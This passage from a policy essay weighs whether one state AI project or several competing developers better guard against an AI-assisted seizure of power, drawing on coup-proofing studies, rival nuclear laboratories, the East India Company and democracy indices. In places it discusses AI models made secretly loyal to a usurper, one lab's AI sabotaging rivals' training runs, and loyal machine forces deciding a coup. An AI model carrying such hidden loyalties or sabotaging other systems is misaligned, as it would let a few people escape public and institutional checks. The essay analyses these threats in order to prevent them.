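These figures assume that the projects fail independently, but a president might coerce all three at once. If he does so with probability *c*, the total risk is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 2.8 percent, which exceeds the single project's 10 percent when *c* is above about 7.4 percent. That comparison holds only if he cannot coerce the single project, for example because several countries control it. If he is equally likely to coerce it, its risk becomes *c* + (1 − *c*) × 10 percent, which is always higher than the risk with three. A common cause of failure then reduces the advantage of having several projects but does not reverse it.

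| Illustrative case | One project | Three projects |
|---|---|---|
| Any one captured project is enough | 10% | 27.1% |
| A usurper needs at least two of the three | 10% | 2.8% |
| One of the three is so far ahead that only its capture matters | 10% | 10% |
| A usurper needs two of the three, and a president has a 20% chance of coercing every project | 28% | 22.2% |

### What the assumptions stand for

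The number of projects a usurper must capture depends on how large an advantage the leading project has. If the other developers cannot understand or resist the leading project's AI, they provide almost no protection, and the risk returns to 10 percent even though the country has three projects.

It is doubtful that rival AI developers are independent of one another, because they share suppliers. They may rent data centres from the same cloud companies, buy the same chips and use one another's models to write code, so someone who compromised a common supplier might reach all of them. Capture could also spread from one project to another. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project with AI that is very good at hacking could sabotage its rivals' training runs, or perhaps even make their models secretly loyal to itself. They think such an attack would be risky for the project unless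 the government supported it or nobody could trace it.

Developers in one country are also subject to the same laws. A president can use procurement rules, security clearances and the Defense Production Act against three companies as well as against one. But three would probably be harder to coerce, because each can sue or go to the press separately and, as Forethought points out, one president would have to deal with them all. If so, *c* is higher for a single project than for three, which strengthens the case for several.

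Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. One reason is the common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with Sagan's example of an aircraft. Each extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines fail, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. An AI project that could seize power alone would be like an engine whose fire can destroy the plane.

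Sagan also worried that guards relax when they expect someone else to catch an intruder. AI developers might do the same if they assumed that a regulator and two competitors were already examining a suspicious model.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard is working for the attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference. Bunn also thought that people could not decide from theory alone how many guards to hire, and recommended collecting data from mock attacks. Developers could run similar exercises by planting a loyalty in a model and asking their rivals to find it, much as Marks and colleagues did with a hidden objective.

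### What happened when rulers divided their armies

The closest historical evidence comes from counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps several armed bodies independent so that each can stop the others.

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) studies how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against coups. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. By Quinlivan's count, Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still in office almost thirty years later, despite military defeats. By 1999, Saddam Hussein had been Iraq's president for twenty years.

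All three regimes had built a second army that reported to the ruler through its own chain of command. Quinlivan argues that such a force only has to be able to fight disloyal troops near the few places that a plotter must take, and doesn't have to be as large as the regular army or able to beat it in a civil war. The Saudis, for example, stationed their regular army near the borders and put National Guard garrisons between it and the capital.

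Three regimes that survived cannot show how often the method fails. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) provides a better test, using data on security forces in many countries over time and sixteen case studies. De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist rather than because plotters found it harder to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, can expect the new regime to demote or disband them.

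De Bruin's later book covers 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she built the book's dataset from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants. She included both rulers who fell and those who survived.

Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and an attempt became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, this increase followed the creation of militias and intelligence services, but new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin thinks the increase occurs because the regular army resents its new rivals, but she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

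She also found that coup attempts, which seldom lead to civil war, are more likely to do so when an armed counterweight exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 turned into a civil war. Powell (2017) expects the effect on civil conflict to depend on how much the ruler fears a coup, since a fearful ruler will be reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital.

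Findings on the effects of counterbalancing differ. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, used data for 1975 to 1999 and found that coup attempts were least likely when a country had about two equally strong military organizations. Attempts were more likely with one dominant organization or with more than two. They found strong support for this pattern in attempts but not in whether attempts succeeded, which is nearly the reverse of De Bruin's result.

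Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) covered the world from 1961 to 2000 and concluded that counterbalancing works. But Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024) notes that this result depended on the measure. The number of ground combat organizations had no significant effect, whereas countries with paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that these methods keep rulers in office longer but leave the general risk of a coup high.

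There is reasonably good evidence that a second force can help defeat a coup, but little agreement on whether it deters coups.

Nearly all of this research is about plots against a sitting ruler. De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups rather than executive coups, and countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States. She told Hamilton College that a counterbalancing force's crucial feature is that it reports to the regime independently of the military, often directly to the executive. That makes it useful against a rebellious general but not against the ruler it serves. Saddam and Asad used such forces to keep their dictatorships in power.

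### How far AI developers resemble armies

AI developers probably have the same incentive to resist. A usurper who controlled one developer would want to close the others or take their computing power, so the owners and staff of the other developers would have good reason to oppose him. They might not need AI as good as his. Just as a parallel army can be smaller than the regular one, a developer with slightly weaker AI could still help the armed forces defend their networks or warn them that a model was behaving strangely.

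A rival AI developer has no troops to stop a usurper. It can only warn people who do, and it has to do so before the usurper controls their machines. It also cannot see a secret loyalty in a competitor's unreleased model the way soldiers can see tanks moving through a city. Anthropic and OpenAI did test each other's public models in 2025 and publish the results, but each company decided what the other could examine. Rivals would need a legal right of access to be a dependable check on a company with something to hide.

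AI would also remove a limit that made the rulers Quinlivan studied share power. They could trust only a few people, often relatives or members of their own tribe. Quinlivan calculated that a community with Iraq's age structure would need more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers, even if every man between 20 and 39 served. Saddam's Republican Guard was about the size of a brigade when war with Iran began in 1980. As it grew to 28 brigades, he had to recruit well beyond his inner circle, and after the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the regular Guard. A ruler with AI loyal to him could copy it into every machine he owned, so the number of people he trusted would no longer limit the size of his loyal force.

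De Bruin's result on new forces may also matter for the timing of any merger. If a government created a central project and later tried to split it up, the project's director would expect to lose most of his power and might try to seize control before the split. Keeping existing companies separate gives nobody that motive. This inference is speculative because even for armies, it is unclear whether the new force causes the coup attempt.

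Relying on rival AI programs to prevent a seizure of power carries a risk of civil war. If a usurper's AI fought forces using a competitor's AI, a failed seizure could kill far more people than a quick success would.

### Whether rivals could check the leader today

In late 2026 the best public models were close in ability. In November, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, another Google model, open only to selected users, had ranked first. When Epoch AI, a research group, tried the models on its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

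With gaps this small, each of the three companies could probably understand the others' public models well enough to find serious faults in them. Today's frontier therefore looks more like a case where a usurper would need to capture two projects than one where capturing the leader would be enough.

Public rankings don't cover unreleased models, so a developer could be several months further ahead than its rivals realize. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it the following April.

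A lead of several months is small at the present pace, but it could become large if AI speeds up AI research. At the speed Davidson thinks possible, a four-month lead could be as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay coherent for a page and could not have been used to audit ChatGPT.

Such a gap might not last. If a rival automated its own research four months later, it would start to catch up, so the most dangerous period might be about as long as the original lead. But the leader could use those months to buy more chips, sabotage its competitors, or persuade the government to restrict them.

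Davidson and colleagues also give reasons to expect more competition. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy developers could often match frontier models one or two years later. One dataset of the most expensive models included four groups before 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues still judged in 2025 that the number of frontier projects was more likely to shrink. Competitors a year behind may keep prices down, but they would arrive too late to stop a seizure that took a few months.

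### Two weapons laboratories under one president

A government that wanted to own its AI projects could still try to keep them competing with each other. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons since 1952. Edward Teller and others thought that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and persuaded the government to open a second laboratory at Livermore in California. Livermore's first two test devices largely failed, but it later designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile.

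The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos has led them to check each other's work. In the 1980s Teller promoted a Livermore project for an X-ray laser that would shoot down missiles, and physicists at Los Alamos found that a faulty measuring instrument had probably exaggerated its brightness. The two laboratories have also reviewed each other's warheads since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Few people outside them would have known enough to do either job. Two state AI laboratories could likewise check each other's models for secret loyalties.

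Los Alamos and Livermore are less independent than their rivalry suggests. The University of California ran both laboratories for more than fifty years and still helps to manage them. In 1995 an advisory panel recommended moving most of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos to save money, but President Clinton kept both laboratories. Rival AI laboratories would need far more expensive equipment, so the pressure to merge them would probably be stronger, especially if officials believed that China was catching up.

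A usurper would also gain less from capturing a weapons laboratory than from capturing an AI laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore design warheads, but the armed forces hold the finished weapons. An AI laboratory holds the finished model itself, and its director can start using it the day training ends. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a second laboratory's approval before the first could run its strongest models at full scale.

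Neither weapons laboratory has ever been a check on a president, since both depend on the Energy Department for their money and clearances. But Congress did make it harder for officials to hide bad news about the weapons. Each year the laboratory directors assess whether the warheads are safe and reliable. The energy and defense secretaries must pass these assessments to the president unchanged, and he must send them on to Congress. A similar law for AI could require each laboratory to report what it found in the other's models. A president might still replace a director whose report he disliked, but he would know that Congress was expecting the report.

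## What the historical record says about who seizes power

Most people who have taken over a state were already part of it, either as officers or as its leader. A president who replaces a laboratory director over an unwelcome report is likewise using an office he already holds. Company heads rarely appear in the record, but very few of them have ever had the means to take over a state.

### Counting coups, executive coups and backsliding

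The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), which draws on Powell and Thyne's data, counts more than 490 successful and failed coups since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds 245 successful removals in the same data up to 2024, so about half of all attempts worked. There have been roughly 12,000 country-years (one country for one year) since 1950, so the average country had about a 4 percent chance of an attempt in any year. These totals will change, because Powell and Thyne have added the August 2026 attempt in Niger only provisionally and expect to make substantial revisions.

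The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* starts in 1945 and uses a wider definition that includes some seizures by sitting leaders and plots that were never attempted. Soldiers lead most coups, and civilians lead only a few. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified who led 474 coups and found that senior officers were the largest group.

Goldsmith's 147 cases are the broadest recent count of executive coups because they include coups by dictators as well as elected leaders. In The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?*, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright count only coups by democratically elected leaders. They require an illegal act against another part of the state, so they exclude Evo Morales, because Bolivia's courts let him run again despite term limits. They include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

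More than four in five of the attempts by sitting leaders that Chin and Wright recorded succeeded. This is presumably in part because a sitting leader can gauge his support before he acts, and the data omit leaders who sound out their generals and give up. Leaders who illegally extend their own rule also tend to last longer than leaders installed by a coup, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

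In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) count any major expansion of power by a sitting leader, whether or not it involves a sudden illegal act. Their definition covers both democracies and dictatorships, and includes acts from closing a parliament to evading a term limit.

The V-Dem Institute instead tracks declines in electoral democracy, which it scores from 0 to 1 for each country. It records an episode of "autocratization" when yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1. An episode can begin in a democracy or a dictatorship, and it counts even if nobody has finished taking power.

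| What the dataset counts | Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups against a sitting executive | Powell and Thyne | 1950 to 2026 | More than 490 attempts, about half successful |
| Coups and plots, widely defined | Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 472 successes, 408 failed attempts, 281 conspiracies |
| Executive coups in any regime | Goldsmith | 1950 to 2022 | 147 |
| Executive coups by elected leaders | Chin and Wright | 1945 to 2024 | 46 attempts, over four-fifths successful |
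| Takeovers by sitting leaders, sudden or gradual | Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918 to 2019 | 495, by 279 leaders in 132 countries |
| Episodes of autocratization | V-Dem Institute | Past 25 years | 105 in 75 countries, with 44 countries in an episode in 2025 |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases twice. On the narrow definitions, soldiers have seized power more often than sitting leaders have, but on Baturo and Tolstrup's wider count, leaders have done so at least as often. Chin and Wright found that coups caused most democratic breakdowns during the Cold War and that executive coups have caused most of them since. A third of the executive coup attempts in their data came in the last ten years.

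Coups still happen, though. In *Coup Contagion?* (allAfrica, December 2025), Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count eleven successful military takeovers and five failed attempts in Africa since 2020. They think plotters study how others have fared, and that recent plotters have seen cheering crowds and weak international penalties.

### How few soldiers it has taken

The sixty soldiers who deposed Dahomey's president in 1967 were an extreme case, but small forces have also seized power in much larger countries. In 1961 Park Chung-hee took control of South Korea with about 3,500 soldiers, or 0.6 percent of an army of some 600,000.

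Davidson applied this to AI in his interview with AXRP. He thinks that if 10 percent of an army's machines were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 percent would win. A cautious designer might well make the mistake of choosing inaction as the safe default.

A small force fails if the rest of the army expects it to fail. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards took the lower house of parliament hostage. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform that night to say he had ordered the army to uphold the constitution. The guards surrendered the next day, although they had a larger force and a better target than the plotters in Dahomey.

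### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company is the best-known company to become a government. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and by the 1750s it had its own soldiers in India to protect its trading posts. In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the city for the Company and then conspired against Siraj with local bankers and Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, about 3,000 Company troops faced an army of perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of that army out of the fighting. The Company made him ruler, and he paid it and its officers enormous sums.

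Plassey was closer to a coup than a conquest, since an insider let a small force win by keeping a larger one out of the fight. The Company removed Mir Jafar three years later when he could not keep up the payments. It then defeated the next ruler and the Mughal emperor, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Those taxes helped pay for an army that had grown to around 200,000 men by the early 1800s.

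The British state was slow to intervene, partly because the East India Company had been paying it £400,000 a year since 1767. Parliament imposed real controls only when the Company nearly went bankrupt, soon after a terrible famine in Bengal. In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million and appointed a governor-general and council to govern Bengal.

Ten years later Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed going much further and giving control of the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents warned that his allies would then control thousands of lucrative appointments in India and could use them to dominate British politics. King George III got the House of Lords to defeat the bill, then dismissed the government. In 1784 the new prime minister, William Pitt, passed an act that let a board of ministers direct the Company's political and military policy but left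 most appointments with the Company's directors.

Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833, after which its only role was to govern. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and a century after the Battle of Plassey.

Aschenbrenner could fairly cite the history of the East India Company. A company with its own army and revenue took over a state, and its home government took no serious action for sixteen years. But the Company never came close to overthrowing the British government, which eventually controlled it by law without owning it. That supports the view that a state can restrain a company from outside. When the Crown took over the Company's rule in 1858, Indians still had a ruler who was not accountable to them.

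The dispute over Fox's bill bears most directly on AI, because it was about what would happen in Britain if one faction took over a powerful company. Pitt divided control of the Company, and that arrangement lasted for more than seventy years. But appointments in India were a much weaker political weapon than advanced AI would be, and the Company's directors had time to defend their share of the power.

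Several other companies have governed territory, including the British South Africa Company, which ruled Southern Rhodesia until 1923. Private money has also helped to overthrow governments. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, backed a small expedition with hired gunmen that helped a former president, Manuel Bonilla, return to power in Honduras. Bonilla then rewarded him with land and tax concessions. Like Clive, Zemurray attacked a weak foreign state through a local ally with some claim to office. An AI company might similarly threaten a small foreign country long before it could threaten the US government.

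### Why the raw counts mislead

Since 1950 no company appears to have taken over its home state, but how reassuring this is depends on how often a company had the means to do so. When something has never happened in *n* independent chances, statisticians can usually rule out a risk above about 3/*n* per chance with 95 percent confidence. That limit would be 0.025 percent a year if a company had the means in all 12,000 country-years since 1950, but about 14 percent a year if a company had the means in only 20 of them. The true number may be zero, in which case we can learn nothing from the record about a company that does have the means.

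Every country has had a leader in every year, so the historical record is a good guide to how often leaders seized power while they needed other people to carry out their orders. Chin and Wright found that most failed executive coups failed because military and party elites defected. If AI replaces the people who would have defected, leaders should succeed more often, and some who would otherwise not have tried may do so.

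AI could therefore make both dangers greater than the historical record suggests. The record probably understates the danger from companies more, because AI would give them an ability they have never had in their home countries, whereas it would improve one that a leader already has.

### Wealth, age and type of regime

Coups are mainly a problem of poor countries. John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest than in the richest. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed at a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975.

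Hungary is much richer than Argentina was, and V-Dem still classed it as an electoral autocracy in 2025, meaning a country that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. Its voters then removed Orbán, so people can argue about whether Hungarian democracy had collapsed. But it had certainly weakened a great deal, without violence and inside the European Union.

Democracies seem to become safer from military coups as they age, but not from takeovers by their own leaders. In a 2015 study that separated the two kinds of breakdown, Svolik found that new democracies that survived long enough became much safer from coups, but he found no similar point after which they became safer from takeovers by incumbents. Davidson draws the same contrast and gives Venezuela as the clearest example of a long-established democracy that its elected leaders dismantled.

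This is one of the better arguments against state control in a country like the United States. A central project would take AI away from company chiefs, who have no record of seizing a rich democracy, and give more of it to the executive, whom rich democracies resist least well. Chin and Wright say that executive coups seldom happen in long-established democracies, where citizens have built up habits and institutions worth defending, but their list includes an attempt in the United States.

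### What the indices say about the United States

The V-Dem Institute reports that the United States' score for liberal democracy, which covers checks on the executive as well as elections, fell by 24 percent in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. Legislative constraints on the executive fell most, losing a third of their value and reaching their lowest level in over a hundred years. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after an executive coup.

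Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) records a much smaller change. It still rates the United States "Free", with 81 points out of 100, down from 84. Freedom House says no other Free country fell further in 2025, though one fell as far. The Century Foundation (2026), a progressive think tank, cut the country's score for whether the executive obeys the law from 4 out of 4 to 2.

V-Dem's index fell by 24 percent and Freedom House's by less than 4 percent largely because they measure different things. Freedom House adds up points for a wide range of political rights and civil liberties, and Americans' rights to worship or move house did not change much in 2025. V-Dem gives much more weight to whether legislatures and courts can restrain the executive, which makes its index more relevant to deciding whether to put AI under a president.

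V-Dem's comparison with coups needs some care, because the size of a drop in a country's score doesn't show how democratic the country still is. Myanmar's generals abolished an elected government in 2021, while the United States still has one. V-Dem writes that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy, but its table marks the country as a borderline case that measurement error might have put in the wrong category. V-Dem also describes American elections as stable so far, but it scores elections only in national election years, so its experts had not reassessed them in 2025 and will next be able to do so after the November 2026 midterms.

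A more basic dispute concerns the country specialists V-Dem relies on for most of its indicators, whose answers it combines statistically. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that these experts may have become gloomier as news coverage of backsliding grew. On measures that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, they found little evidence of a global democratic decline over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that they found no sign of growing pessimism in their data, and that a leader can weaken courts and the press for years before the effects show in election results.

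Little and Meng's criticism is about a worldwide average, so it casts less doubt on a sharp fall in one country in one year. The American scores also fit undisputed events, such as Trump's dismissal of inspectors general without the legally required notice. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figure of 24 percent.

### China, where developers already answer to the ruling party

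China's AI developers are mostly private companies, but the state is clearly in charge. Companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, and rules from 2023 require the chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values". In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. Ma stayed out of public view for months and later gave up control of the company.

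State control therefore makes it very unlikely that the head of a Chinese company will seize the state, and the government achieved this without nationalizing the developers. But very little restrains the person at the top. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2, which let Xi Jinping stay on indefinitely. He still seems to worry about his generals. In October 2025 the party expelled nine of them, including He Weidong, one of the country's most senior officers. The generals are one of the few groups Xi still has to watch, and he would no longer need to if he had an army of machines that obeyed him personally.

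### Whether it matters who governs

Aschenbrenner claims that the United States will need a government project "regardless of the Administration", but China shows the limits of this claim. It is weaker wherever and whenever the institutions that restrain a bad leader are weaker, so he presumably would not extend it to every regime.

A state-controlled AGI project will outlast any one president, so trusting the current president is not enough to make state control acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that four presidents control the project in turn. Three of them each have a 5 percent chance of trying to seize power, the fourth has a 40 percent chance, and the country's institutions stop nine attempts in ten. The chance that at least one president succeeds is about 5.4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the first three alone. If the fourth president first weakens the institutions so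 that they stop only half of his attempts, the total rises to about 21 percent.

A trustworthy president who creates a central project is therefore mostly taking a risk on his successors. He cannot count on a later president to return the AI to private owners, because the leader most likely to misuse it is also the least likely to give it up. The same reasoning applies to whoever chairs an AI company's board, and waiting for a better government could leave a company chief unrestrained. But voters have at least some say in who becomes the next president, which may be the best remaining argument for Aschenbrenner's position if courts and Congress turn out to be weaker than he assumed.

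### Estimates of the risk

There are very few published estimates of how likely an AI-assisted seizure of power is. Davidson's estimate of 10 percent for the United States is, as he said, one person's guess.

The historical data allow a crude comparison with Davidson's number. A third of Chin and Wright's 46 attempts is about 15 in ten years. With roughly 90 democracies in the world, that is 1.7 percent per democracy per year, or about 15 percent over a decade. The figure for a rich, old democracy should be a good deal lower, and AI might raise it again by an amount that cannot be estimated from any dataset. The rough match does not confirm Davidson's number, because he also counted companies and was considering a technology that does not appear in the data.

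Surveys have addressed the question only indirectly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved. Nearly three-quarters chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question measured concern rather than probability, and it covered rulers who were already in power. A smaller survey in 2021, by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, asked 75 specialists in AI safety and governance how likely different causes would be if AI led to an existential catastrophe. It put nearly all deliberate misuse outside war into a single category, which would have included a coup by a president, a coup by a company chief and a terrorist attack.
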